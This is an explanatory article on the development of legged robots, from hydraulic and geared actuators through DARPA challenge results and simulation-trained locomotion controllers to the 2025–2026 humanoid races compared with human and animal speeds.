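For a small rotor with a moment of inertia J = 0.0001 kg m², a 100:1 gear adds 1 kg m² at the joint. A 3 kg leg half a metre long has about a quarter of that inertia about the hip. When the foot hits a rock, the impact is as hard as if the foot weighed four kilograms more, and friction in the gears makes it even harder for the leg to give way. With a 6:1 gear, the same rotor would add the equivalent of 14 grams at the foot. A motor strong enough to drive the leg through a 6:1 gear needs a larger rotor, but even one with ten times the inertia would add less than 150 grams.

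Hydraulic cylinders produce large forces without gears and have a high power-to-weight ratio, so Raibert used them in his running machines. However, they also leak, make noise and waste energy.

Series elastic actuators put a spring between an electric motor's gears and the joint. The spring softens impacts, and its stretch shows how much force the leg is applying. However, it also delays the motor's push and can start to oscillate if the controller changes the force too quickly.

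The third solution is a wide, flat motor with a low gear ratio. Magnetic forces act farther from the centre in a wide rotor, so they produce more torque. Frey and colleagues explain that the torque at the joint is nearly proportional to the electric current because there is so little friction and inertia. The controller can therefore set the force on the ground without a separate force sensor. These motors have to produce more torque themselves, which is probably part of why Raibo2's motors lost so much power as heat.

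### BigDog and LS3

BigDog, a 109 kg robot that Boston Dynamics built for DARPA in the 2000s, had hydraulic legs powered by a petrol engine. It balanced dynamically, using its measured speed to choose where to put its feet, as the hoppers had done. Boston Dynamics reported that it climbed slopes of up to 35 degrees, bounded at about 11 km/h in the laboratory and once walked 10 km in two and a half hours. It could also recover after slipping on ice.

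BigDog was the first convincing evidence that a machine could use dynamic balance on natural ground while carrying its own power and computers. DARPA then paid for a larger version, LS3, meant to carry 180 kg for 32 kilometres in a day without refuelling. According to Frey and colleagues, the field tests in this period were the largest ever reported for a legged robot. The US Marine Corps abandoned LS3 in 2015, largely because it sounded like a lawnmower and would give away the position of troops trying to stay hidden.

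BigDog's successes demonstrated balance more than the ability to choose a route. A legged robot can recover from many small slips by quickly taking another step, but this doesn't help where only a few footholds will bear its weight. Boston Dynamics also built WildCat, a galloping robot designed for speed.

### Falling down in California

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a contest for robots that might help after a disaster. At the 2013 trials, safety lines caught robots that fell, according to *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge*. The finals in June 2015 had no safety lines. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door and crossing rubble or tilted concrete blocks. Of the 23 competing teams, ten earned more than half the points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

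Most of the humanoids fell, and none of the two-legged robots that fell got back up. One team's Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid from Boston Dynamics, fell while getting out of the car and leaked fluid on the ground, as IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows in a photograph.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' explanations and studied the videos for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast. Operators on all of the top six teams made serious mistakes. Undetected software errors caused falls or other trouble for three teams. A Japanese robot fell coming off the blocks after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres. Teams reported their problems voluntarily, so the list is probably incomplete.

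Changes of contact caused a less visible problem. At each moment, Atkeson's controller calculated the best joint forces for the current set of contacts. When a foot landed or a toe lifted, the set changed, and the commands could jump and shake the robot. His team solved this by introducing each new contact gradually in the calculation. No robot used the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to cross the blocks. Extra handholds help people balance and would have helped the robots too, but the controllers would have had to plan each one as another contact.

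Atkeson's team also used an Atlas, and theirs never fell. It moved slowly, finishing its first run with about 30 seconds left. When its software detected signs that the robot was pushing itself over, it stopped the robot so that the operator could intervene. This worked in the contest but would be little use to a robot running down a hill, which cannot stop mid-stride and wait for the operator.

Wheels were often the better choice, even at a contest meant to show the value of robots in human surroundings. The winner, from KAIST, combined legs with wheels. Robots of this kind did well where the floor was flat and the debris light, and most of those with wheels pushed through debris rather than climbing the blocks.

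### Planning half a second ahead

By the time of the challenge, computers were fast enough to plan a robot's movements while it walked. In model predictive control, the controller uses a simplified model of the body to predict its motion over a short period. It searches for foot forces that will keep the predicted height, tilt and speed close to their targets without requiring any foot to pull on the ground or slip. It applies the first part of the plan, measures the resulting motion and calculates a new plan.

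In 2018 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this method in Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot whose motors had low gear ratios. It planned up to half a second ahead, updated the plan 20 to 30 times a second and reached 3 m/s, or 11 km/h. The robot could trot, bound and gallop with the same controller, because only the timing of its footfalls had to change between gaits.

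The timetable is also a weakness. If the plan relies on a push from the left front foot at a particular moment and that foot is still in the air above a hole, the body will start to tip. Frey and colleagues note that the model must stay simple so that the controller can finish its calculations in time for the next command, which makes the robot less reliable when the ground behaves unexpectedly. Engineers hand-coded reflexes for trips and slips but could not foresee every combination of mud, loose stone and grass.

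| Machine | How it balanced | Highest speed reported | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric truck, 1960s | Human driver | 8 km/h (Raibert) | Drivers soon tired |
| Ohio State hexapod, 1977 | Static stability | Several yards a minute (Raibert) | Very slow |
| Adaptive Suspension Vehicle, 1985–1990 | Static stability | 3.6 km/h in forestry trials | Slow, with a small payload |
| One-legged hopper, 1983 | Dynamic stability | 7–8 km/h (Raibert) | Laboratory only |
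| Planar biped, 1989 | Dynamic stability | 21 km/h (Raibert and colleagues) | Could not move sideways |
| ASIMO, 2011 version | Zero-moment point | 9 km/h | Needed firm, regular ground |
| BigDog, 2000s | Dynamic stability | 11 km/h in the laboratory | Noisy, limited choice of footholds |
| Cheetah 3, 2018 | Model predictive control | 11 km/h | Relied on expected footfalls |

### Was the hardware or the control at fault?

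General Electric's walking truck comes closest to a test of whether hardware or control was the bigger problem, because a human operator controlled its 1960s hydraulic legs. The legs were strong and quick enough to climb a pile of railway sleepers, but the operator could not coordinate them for more than 15 minutes. This suggests that for slow walking on rough ground, control was the more serious problem from the start.

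Hardware was the longer-lasting obstacle to running. Raibert had workable rules for balance by 1983, but his control computer was far too big for the robots to carry. Most electric motors with enough torque had gears that made the legs stiff, and hydraulic robots needed a pump and an engine. BigDog overcame these problems, but it was noisy and used a lot of fuel. Motors with low gear ratios later made it possible to build a light, quiet robot that could absorb the impact of landing.

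The 2015 contest supports both explanations. Several teams used the same model of Atlas, yet some of their robots fell and one did not, so the difference must have come largely from software and operators. But the robot was also top-heavy, and its arms were too weak to lift it reliably after a fall. Atkeson's team had something break every few hours or days. At a rehearsal without safety lines, the team skipped most tasks because they expected a single fall to wreck the robot.

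By 2018 walking machines mainly lacked a controller that could handle unexpected ground. Motors with low gear ratios helped but were not essential. ANYmal, one of the first robots to cross difficult natural ground with a controller trained in simulation, still used high-ratio gears in series with springs.

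## How controllers trained in simulation crossed rough ground

In 2020 a four-legged ANYmal robot trotted through mud, snow and running water with a controller trained only on hard ground in a simulation. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and wrote no rule for mud or reflex for a trapped foot.

The controller is a small neural network. It reads the robot's sensors and sets a target angle for each of the 12 joints many times a second. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine which readings lead to which targets. On a real robot, training could take weeks or months of continuous running, with many falls, but falls in simulation do no damage.

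### A reward and one update

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a simulator that ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a desktop computer. Each training session took up to 11 hours. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how simulating thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor cut training time to minutes.

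At every time step, each simulated robot receives a reward. A small example for walking at a commanded speed is

reward = exp(−4(v − v₀)²) − 0.001P

where v is the robot's speed in metres per second, v₀ is the commanded speed and P is the power of the motors in watts. Suppose the command is 1 m/s. A robot that walks at 0.8 m/s on 200 watts earns 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 per step, while one that walks at exactly 1 m/s on 500 watts earns only 0.50. Training would therefore favour the slower walk. If the penalty on power were half as large, both robots would earn 0.75.

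A fall ends the attempt, so the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. If each step's reward counts for half a per cent less than the one before, a steady reward of 0.65 per step adds up to 0.65 ÷ 0.005, or 130. An early fall loses nearly all of that, so this example needs no separate penalty for falling.

In practice, rewards usually have more terms. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) used seven, covering forward speed, turning, steadiness, foot clearance, collisions, smooth foot movement and torque. Choosing the terms and their weights still takes human judgement. In 2019 Hwangbo's team needed about two days to tune the reward for walking and about a week to tune the one for getting up after a fall, because it was hard to quantify which movements might damage the robot. Bjelonic and colleagues later found that four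 terms were enough: commanded speed, energy loss, collisions and how hard the feet land.

The most common way to update the weights is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During training, the controller adds random variation to its actions, and a second network predicts how much reward the robot will collect from its current situation. Suppose a robot approaching a step lifts its left front foot a little higher than usual, clears the edge and collects more reward than predicted. The update then makes the higher lift more likely in similar situations. If the robot instead trips and collects less than predicted, the update makes that movement less likely.

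PPO also limits how far one update can go. Let A be the surplus of actual over predicted reward, and let ρ be the new probability of the action divided by the old one. PPO changes the weights to increase the smaller of two quantities:

ρA and ρ′A

where ρ′ is the same ratio kept between, typically, 0.8 and 1.2. If A is 2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases the result from 2 to 2.4, but raising it further gains nothing. The limit is useful because all the data came from the old controller. A large change could produce a controller that walks quite differently, for which those data are a poor guide. After the update, the robots try again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

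### Making the simulation resemble the robot

A controller that earns a high reward in simulation can still fall over on a real floor. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. It arises partly because training rewards anything that works in the simulator, including tricks that depend on the simulator's errors. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the risers of their simulated stairs sloped slightly and that the controller had learned to use the slope. It did badly on real stairs, so the team rebuilt the simulated ones out of boxes.

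ANYmal's motors were especially hard to simulate, because each drives its joint through gears and a spring, and the software adds delays. At the robot's maximum joint speed of 12 radians per second, a joint turns 7 degrees in a hundredth of a second. Hwangbo's team spent more than a week tuning a conventional motor model, but with a controller trained on that model, the robot could not take a single step without falling.

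The team then recorded more than a million measurements from the 12 motors as the real legs moved for less than four minutes. They used these to train a small network to predict each motor's torque from its recent speed and position error. When the robot walked, the network's typical error was just under 1 newton-metre, compared with 5.7 for a model that assumed perfect motors. Controllers trained with this network could make the real robot walk without further adjustment.

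Engineers also vary the simulation at random, so that the controller cannot depend on any one set of values. In 2019 the team trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, changing the masses of its parts by up to 15 per cent and their centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. Lee's team varied the friction of the ground, with an average coefficient of 0.7 on most terrain and 0.3 on slippery hills. Miki's team also pushed the simulated robots and occasionally made their feet slip. Engineers can also randomly vary delays.

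Frey and colleagues point out that a controller trained to cope with every version of a randomly varied robot is not ideal for any of them. Someone who doesn't know whether the floor is carpet or ice has to walk as though it might be ice. Bjelonic and colleagues instead measured the robot more carefully. They held its body in the air, swung its legs for 20 to 60 seconds and fitted about 49 numbers, including the friction in each joint and the overall delay. They then trained the controller without varying the robot's properties, although they still varied the ground and pushed the robot. The method worked on three main robots and ten others, so randomly varying the robot is one way to close the gap between simulation and reality, but it isn't necessary.

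### A teacher that can see the ground

A robot that begins training on steep stairs learns very little because almost every attempt fails. Lee's team trained its robot on simulated hills, blocks up to 30 cm high and stairs with steps up to 20 cm high, and adjusted the difficulty automatically. The program searched for terrain on which the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 m/s between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. As the controller improved, the robot exceeded 90 per cent on easier terrain, so the program replaced it with harder terrain.

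The robot also has to walk without knowing the exact shape and friction of the ground. When Lee's team trained a network using only what the real robot could sense, it failed to walk on slopes or climb a step even in simulation. They solved this by training two controllers.

The first controller, the teacher, received information that only a simulator can provide, including the exact height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the forces on the feet and any push on the body. Reinforcement learning worked well with this information. The second controller, the student, received only the last two seconds of joint and body movements. The student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher calculated the action it would have taken at each moment, and training reduced the difference between their actions. Because the student was in control, it also received corrections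 for the awkward positions its mistakes led to.

The student had to infer the terrain from its effects on the body. For example, if a leg stops earlier than expected, the foot has probably hit a step. To test whether the student did this, Lee's team trained another network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal signals. When a front foot struck a step, the reconstruction showed higher ground ahead of the robot, and the robot lifted its foot higher on the next swing.

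In rapid motor adaptation, a method introduced in 2021, one network uses the robot's recent movements to estimate properties such as its load and the friction of the ground, and passes the estimate to the network that controls the legs.

### From the laboratory floor to mud

The team tested the 2019 controller only on flat ground indoors. ANYmal reached 1.5 m/s there, about 5 per cent slower than the 1.58 m/s it reached in simulation. It also stood up from all nine positions in which the team placed it, including one almost upside down.

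Lee's controller took ANYmal outdoors a year later. It used only proprioception, the sensing of one's own joints and motion, with no camera or laser. The robot averaged 0.45 m/s on moss, 0.34 m/s in mud and 0.25 m/s in vegetation. An earlier, hand-designed controller managed 0.20 m/s on moss and in mud, and has no recorded speed for vegetation. Those speeds overstate its performance because they leave out the times when the robot fell and someone had to reset it.

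Lee's robot, ANYmal, was still slow. On moss it went less than half as fast as the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle had in its forestry trials. The improvement was in reliability, since the learned controller never failed in the forest tests. The robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load that it had never carried in training, while with the older controller it could not climb any step with that load.

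Surprisingly, practice on rigid ground can prepare a robot for mud and bushes. In dense vegetation, the reconstruction network's output showed a force pushing against the robot's direction of travel. The robot may have coped because the simulation, though it contained no plants, included random pushes, and leaning into a push also works against a bush. Some natural obstacles have no such equivalent in the simulation.

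Lee's controller had a harder test in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest held from 2019 to 2021 in which teams of robots explored tunnels, underground buildings and caves. Operators could steer the robots by radio but could not pick them up. Two ANYmals used the controller in four one-hour missions at the urban stage without a locomotion failure.

A blind robot has to find an obstacle by hitting it, which limits its speed, and some obstacles are dangerous to find this way. Lee and colleagues write that the robot will walk off a cliff if the operator commands it to.

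### A hike in the Alps

Miki and colleagues added exteroception, the sensing of the surroundings, by using cameras or a laser scanner to build a height map of the nearby ground. Such maps are often wrong outdoors. Snow can leave the map empty, an overhanging branch can look like a wall, and tall grass looks as solid as rock.

The team therefore trained the student with faulty maps. In 60 per cent of training runs the map had only ordinary errors. In 30 per cent it had large shifts in height, and in the remaining 10 per cent it was almost useless. The student learned to control how much of the map it used, and to rely on what it sensed through its legs when that conflicted with the map.

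This worked in simple tests on the real robot. ANYmal stepped onto a block of foam that looked solid, but corrected its estimate of the ground when its foot sank. When the team covered its sensors, it bumped into the first stair and then climbed the rest. With working sensors, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while Lee's blind controller began to fail at 20 cm. It was also twice as fast as Lee's controller on flat ground, at 1.2 m/s.

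The longest outdoor test was a 2.2 km hiking route on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. The route had 120 metres of climbing, wet rock, tree roots and slopes of up to 38 per cent. ANYmal reached the top in 31 minutes, compared with the 35 posted on the hiking signs, and completed the route in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking planner. It did not fall, and people helped only by reattaching one of its shoes and changing its batteries.

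The comparison with human hikers is of limited value because the robot averaged only 0.47 m/s, or 1.7 km/h, and was measured against an estimate rather than a person. Naismith's rule, which hillwalkers use to plan trips, allows an hour for every 5 km and another for every 600 metres of climbing. It gives about 38 minutes for this route, although roots and wet rock would slow most people down. The hike is good evidence that a robot could cover a real mountain path at a leisurely human pace.

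In the Subterranean Challenge final, four ANYmals with this controller explored more than 1.7 km without falling, and their team won. Frey and colleagues note that most finalist teams used four-legged robots.

### Climbing, jumping and changing gait

Miki's controller could walk over obstacles but not climb onto high ledges. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a system that selected from several learned skills as the robot moved, without a premade map of the course. ANYmal climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high, about three times the height of the steps in Miki's test. It needed the full torque of its motors to do so.

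It is less clear how well these skills transfer to new places. *ANYmal Parkour* reports that they worked in more complicated scenes than those used in training. But Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, object that the system is limited to the kinds of obstacle each skill was trained on. Both claims can be true, since a robot may handle a new arrangement of boxes but have no skill for a fallen tree. Kang and colleagues also note that obstacle controllers have typically been limited to about 1 m/s. One recent exception was more agile but relied on indoor motion capture to track the robot.

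Kang's robot, KAIST HOUND, runs outdoors with its own sensors and computer. The team first calculated 180,000 short movements of a simplified robot on flat ground. They used these movements to train a network to produce the motor torques for two gaits, the trot and the bound. In a bound, the two front legs push off together, then the two hind legs. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose between the gaits and adjust the torques for obstacles.

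HOUND covered 1.1 km of a university campus and 0.34 km of forest with fallen trees, roots and slippery leaves. It trotted over irregular ground and bounded over logs. Indoors, it briefly reached 4.25 m/s while crossing a step 60 cm high. In one test a leg broke, and the robot kept its balance by moving the damaged leg differently.

The highest speed in the paper is 6 m/s, but HOUND reached it only for an instant, just before landing from a jump down three steps, and cannot hold it across a forest. The steps were 90 cm high in total, and a fall from that height gives a downward speed of 4.2 m/s. If the 6 m/s figure includes downward motion, the robot needed a forward speed of only 4.3 m/s to reach it.

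The paper's success rates come from simulation, where the team could test hundreds of robots at once. A controller that chose automatically between trotting and bounding scored best in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for one that always bounded and 24 per cent for one that always trotted. Its lowest score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.71, while both single-gait controllers fell below 0.15 in their worst cases. For the outdoor tests, the team reported one run on each route, which is too few to calculate a success rate.

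A four-legged robot may need more than two gaits. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained one controller to use 11 gaits on slopes, stairs, gaps and other rough terrain. They compared the gaits in simulation at four speeds, from 0.5 to 2 m/s, and five levels of difficulty. Each gait was the best for energy use, steadiness or smoothness in at least one case.

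That result is weaker than it sounds because seven terrains, five difficulties, four speeds and three measures give 420 chances to come first, and the comparison counted near-ties. The results for the trot are more useful. Reinforcement learning most often produces this gait when engineers do not specify one. The trot kept the body steadiest in more than half of the cases but used the least energy in only about a quarter. A controller that was free to develop its own gait was usually not the best either, so training can produce a gait that works even when a better one exists. Bellegarda and Ijspeert also ran their controller on two small commercial robots, but the comparison of gaits comes from simulation.

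The table includes only trials on physical robots.

| Controller | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019 | Flat laboratory floor | 1.5 m/s; stood up from nine positions |
| Lee and colleagues, 2020 | Moss, mud and vegetation | 0.25–0.45 m/s, no falls |
| Miki and colleagues, 2022 | 2.2 km mountain path | 0.47 m/s on average, no falls |
| *ANYmal Parkour*, 2023 | Obstacle course | Climbed a 0.9-metre platform |
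| Kang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.34 km of forest | Completed the route |
| Kang and colleagues, 2026 | 60 cm step indoors | 4.25 m/s for a moment |

### Vegetation, soft ground and footholds

Frey and colleagues' review, published in July 2026, lists several situations that simulators still cannot reproduce well, including feet tangled in vegetation and ground that gives way. Engineers cannot give a controller realistic practice in these situations, so they have to hope that its training on rigid ground is close enough. That training was enough for Lee's ANYmal to cross both mud and bushes. A bramble looped around an ankle may be harder than a bush, because the robot has to pull its foot back before it can step forward. Miki and colleagues reported that their controller could not free a leg stuck in a narrow hole.

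Another unsolved problem is choosing footholds by what the ground is made of. A height map shows the shape of a log or a stone, but not whether the log is rotten or the stone is wet. ANYmal could discover that the foam block was soft by stepping on it, but on a steep slope one bad step may cause a fall that ends the run. People avoid many such mistakes by looking a few steps ahead and recognising loose stones or weak branches.

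Cameras could provide this information, but training with them is difficult. The simulator would have to render wet moss realistically and also make the foot slip on it correctly. Frey and colleagues consider the second requirement the main bottleneck. Recordings from real robots would help, but they are expensive to collect on rough ground, and existing collections are much smaller and less varied than those for self-driving cars.

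The sensors can also fail. HOUND's laser scanner gave unreliable readings and sometimes shut down during fast running, because impacts shook it with accelerations of more than ten times gravity. Kang's team fixed this with a 3D-printed vibration absorber.

Nobody can yet guarantee that one of these controllers is safe on natural ground. Mathematical methods can prove that some systems will never enter a dangerous state, but only if someone can define which states are safe. That is hard when the robot cannot see all the terrain or predict how it will move. Frey and colleagues describe a substantial gap between what legged robots can do and what anyone can prove about them.

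A few successful trials are a poor substitute for such a proof. A robot that fell once every 730 metres on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing the Etzel route without a fall, and a 63 per cent chance of doing the same on HOUND's forest run. Miki's controller had other successful outings, so its record is better than the hike alone shows, but a rescue team would want to know how often it falls in hundreds of kilometres of walking. Controllers are also hard to compare because most teams use their own modified robots and there is no standard course.

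### No animal on the same course

None of these outdoor trials timed an animal over the same ground. The estimated hiking times for people on the Etzel are the closest thing to a direct comparison.

Separate studies allow only a rough comparison between these robots and running animals. The wild cheetahs in Botswana ran at similar speeds in open grassland and dense vegetation, while Lee's ANYmal was little more than half as fast in vegetation as on moss. The cheetahs' average top speed was more than three times the peak speed HOUND briefly reached over the indoor step. But cheetahs are exceptional runners, and a dog of HOUND's weight would be a fairer comparison.

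The robots are also less suited to the sharp turns at the end of a chase. HOUND's controller was built mainly for running and jumping straight ahead, and Kang and colleagues list rapid turning and sideways walking as future work.

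## How well legged robots run beside animals

Robots are easier to compare with living runners on flat ground, because both now race over the same distances. In 2025 an untrained adult could have beaten the fastest humanoid over 100 metres at the Beijing robot games. A year later, humanoids ran faster than the men's world records for 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and the half marathon, although the quickest ended their sprints by crashing into padding. Greyhounds, horses and cheetahs are still much faster than humanoids.

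### From 21.50 seconds to 8.64

For years the fastest legged robots had four legs. Boston Dynamics' 154 kg WildCat reached 8.8 m/s. KAIST's HOUND reached 6.5 m/s, according to Tao and colleagues, and held the record for electric four-legged robots until their BP2 beat it. Two-legged robots were slower. In May 2022 Cassie, a pair of robotic legs at Oregon State University, ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds, starting and finishing in a standing position.

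Humanoids were hardly any faster at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025. Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. At the second games, on 22 August 2026, a robot of the same name ran a heat in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's 9.58. According to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), Lightning, from the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished that heat in 9.47 seconds. Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86 seconds in a later round and won the final on 26 August in 8.64.

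Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) puts the best time of 2025 at "over 12 seconds", but Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026), published four days earlier, gives 21.50 seconds, as other outlets do. The later article may have mistakenly given the improvement from 21.50 to 8.64, which is 12.86 seconds, instead of the old time.

An exhibitor at a Shanghai trade fair was still quoting a time of 8.64 seconds in November 2026, according to Mondo's *Kineski robot brži od Juseina Bolta*, so the record had probably not been broken again by then.

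| Runner | Kind of speed | m/s | km/h | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, 2022 | 100 m in 24.73 s | 4.0 | 15 | Two legs, no upper body |
| HOUND | Peak | 6.5 | 23 | Four legs, electric |
| WildCat | Peak | 8.8 | 32 | Four legs, hydraulic |
| BP2 | Peak, outdoors | 10.7 | 39 | Four legs, level concrete |
| BP2 | Peak, treadmill | 13.2 | 48 | No air resistance |
| BP2 | 100 m in 12.2 s | 8.2 | 30 | Standing start |
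| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | 100 m in 21.50 s | 4.7 | 17 | Humanoid |
| Tiangong Ultra, 2026 | 100 m in 8.64 s | 11.6 | 42 | Indoor track, padded wall |
| Lightning, 2026 | Peak in a 100 m test | 14.5 | 52 | Figure from Chinese state media |
| Tiangong Ultra, 2026 | 400 m in 38.15 s | 10.5 | 38 | Indoor track |
| Winning humanoid, 2026 | 1,500 m in 2:21.64 | 10.6 | 38 | Indoor track |
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | Half marathon in 2:40:42 | 2.2 | 8 | Followed a human pacer |
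| Lightning, 2026 | Half marathon in 50:26 | 7.0 | 25 | Autonomous, helped up after a fall |
| Honor robot, 2026 | Half marathon in 48:19 | 7.3 | 26 | Remote-controlled |
| Human | 100 m in 9.58 s | 10.4 | 38 | World record |
| Human | 400 m in 43.03 s | 9.3 | 33 | World record |
| Human | 1,500 m in 3:26.00 | 7.3 | 26 | World record |
| Human | Half marathon in 56:51 | 6.2 | 22 | Best time, August 2026 |
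| Greyhound | Racing speed | 18 | 65 | Racetrack |
| Thoroughbred | Sustained, 402 m | 20.2 | 73 | Racetrack |
| Cheetah, tame | Sustained, 201 m | 28.6 | 103 | Moving start |

Over 100 metres, the fastest humanoid averages a little more than half the speed of a Thoroughbred and 40 per cent of the speed of Sharp's cheetah. These comparisons slightly favour the animals, because the cheetah had a run-up and the robot started from rest.

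The robots lose far less speed than people over longer races. BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) gives the winning times for 400 and 1,500 metres. The robots' average speed was only 9 per cent lower over 1,500 metres than over 100 metres, compared with 30 per cent lower for the human records. Over 1,500 metres, a good racehorse would still easily beat such a robot, but a cheetah might well lose to it, since none of the collared cheetahs in Botswana ran more than 559 metres at a stretch.

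Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that the robots' times do not replace the human records, because the robots ran in their own categories and under their own conditions.

### The half marathon and its two winners

Beijing held the first half marathon for humanoids in April 2025, with a separate lane beside the human runners. TechRadar's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* describes a course with 14 turns and slopes of up to 9 degrees. Teams could change batteries or, for a time penalty, substitute another robot. Most of the robots had operators jogging beside them with remote controls. Six of the 21 robots finished. Tiangong Ultra, which followed a human pacer wearing a signalling device on his back, won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds after three battery changes.

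More than 100 teams entered the second race on 19 April 2026. About 40 per cent of the robots found their own way along the course and people steered the rest, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19. The official winner was Lightning, which some reports call Flash. It steered itself and finished in 50:26.

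The slower robot won because of the scoring rules. Macao News' *Shenzhen's Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon* reports that the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2 to encourage autonomous navigation. This raised the faster robot's time from 48:19 to 57:59, more than seven minutes behind Lightning.

News reports differ on which run they present as the record. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) mentions only the 50:26 run. The Associated Press gives both times and attributes the 48:19 to Chinese state media. The reports that include the faster run agree on its time and that the robot was remote-controlled. Both robots also beat Yomif Kejelcha's later 56:51, so the comparison with people is the same whichever run is counted.

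Lightning hit a barricade on the last stretch and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Another robot fell near the start and continued with packing tape around its upper body. A third crossed the finish line, then veered off the course and landed in a bush.

During its 2024 marathon, Raibo2 also relied on an operator, who steered it using pictures from a camera on its head, according to Popular Science's *Robot dog runs a marathon faster than the average human*. The robot controlled its own balance and footfalls. Autonomous navigation would have needed more computing power and shortened its range.

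### How a robot sprints

Bolt's 2009 record took 41 steps, or about 2.4 metres per step. Tiangong Ultra appears to have taken more than 50 steps in its 9.39-second run, according to a Reuters video analysis in Geo News' *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), so its steps were shorter than two metres on average. The robot stood still for almost a second after the start, so it must have taken about six steps a second once it was moving, compared with a little over four for Bolt.

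Short steps may help the robot keep its balance. Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in South Korea, thinks the gait makes use of what the motors do best rather than copying human sprinters. Unlike a muscle, an electric motor can turn a joint directly.

The robots are weakest at the start. Sprinters push against blocks, but Tiangong Ultra starts upright. Iain Hunter, who studies sprinting at Brigham Young University, estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before the robot. His estimate seems too high. Bolt needs about 1.3 seconds to cover five metres, so a gap that large would have left the robot little more than six seconds for the other 95. It would have had to average over 15 m/s, more than the top speed reported for Lightning. A gap of about one second is more plausible, and most of that would come from the robot's late reaction.

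People begin to tire before the end of a 100-metre race, and even Bolt slowed over the last 20 metres. Tiangong Ultra held its top speed to the finish, then ran into a padded wall. In the first heat, it had stumbled into the crowd, while Lightning collapsed and was carried off on a stretcher. Cassie was far slower, but it could stop and stand at the end of its run.

Honor and the Beijing centre both adapted their robots for racing. The Beijing centre made Tiangong Ultra's torso and waist lighter and improved its motors, range of movement and control software. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres after the half marathon, to 1.05 metres. At 14.5 m/s, legs of that length give a Froude number, which adjusts speed for leg length, of about 20. Bolt's was 17 at his peak, so by this measure the robot is only slightly ahead of the best human. A cheetah with legs about 75 centimetres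 long would have a Froude number of more than 100 at the speed Sharp measured.

### Was BP2 the first above 10 m/s?

Tao and colleagues call BP2 the first legged robot to exceed 10 m/s. It reached 10.74 m/s on concrete, and the team used a laser to check that the ground was flat. An external tracking system measured the speed, and satellite positioning on the robot confirmed it.

The humanoids of August 2026 were faster than BP2. Tiangong Ultra's heat of 9.39 seconds gives an average of 10.65 m/s, including the start from rest, so its peak must have been well above BP2's 10.74 m/s. Lightning's reported 14.5 m/s also exceeds the 13.2 m/s that BP2 reached on a treadmill. BP2 may still have been the first above 10 m/s, but its paper does not date the record runs, so it is safer to call it the fastest four-legged robot.

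The robot BP2 ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds. Its team also timed a trained sprinter at 11.2 seconds and untrained adults at 16.1. BP2 hardly slowed once it was up to speed, and it lost nearly all of the one second to the sprinter in the first five metres, where its average acceleration was 2.38 m/s², about half the sprinter's 4.8.

According to the paper, 12.2 seconds meets China's Level II standard for athletes. The paper lists that standard as 11.74 seconds for men and 13.04 for women, so the claim holds only for the women's standard. By the men's standards, BP2 would reach Level III.

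Robots tire in a sense, because their motors produce less torque as they overheat. Eventually the robot has too little torque to keep its balance. On the treadmill, BP2 ran above 10 m/s for 86 seconds, covering at least 860 metres. Its hardest-working hip joint warmed by about 1.8 °C per second, or roughly 155 °C in total. Liquid cooling probably helped Honor's Lightning run for 50 minutes.

BP2 is still slow for its weight. Its outdoor record is 39 km/h, while the curve that Hirt and colleagues fitted to animal speeds gives about 60 km/h for a 36 kg animal.

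### How swinging legs can help one another

Most designers of legged robots make the legs as light as possible, since a light leg is easier to swing and hits the ground with less force. But cheetahs and greyhounds have fairly heavy legs. Tao and colleagues argue that leg weight can be useful at high speed, because moving one part of the body can help turn another.

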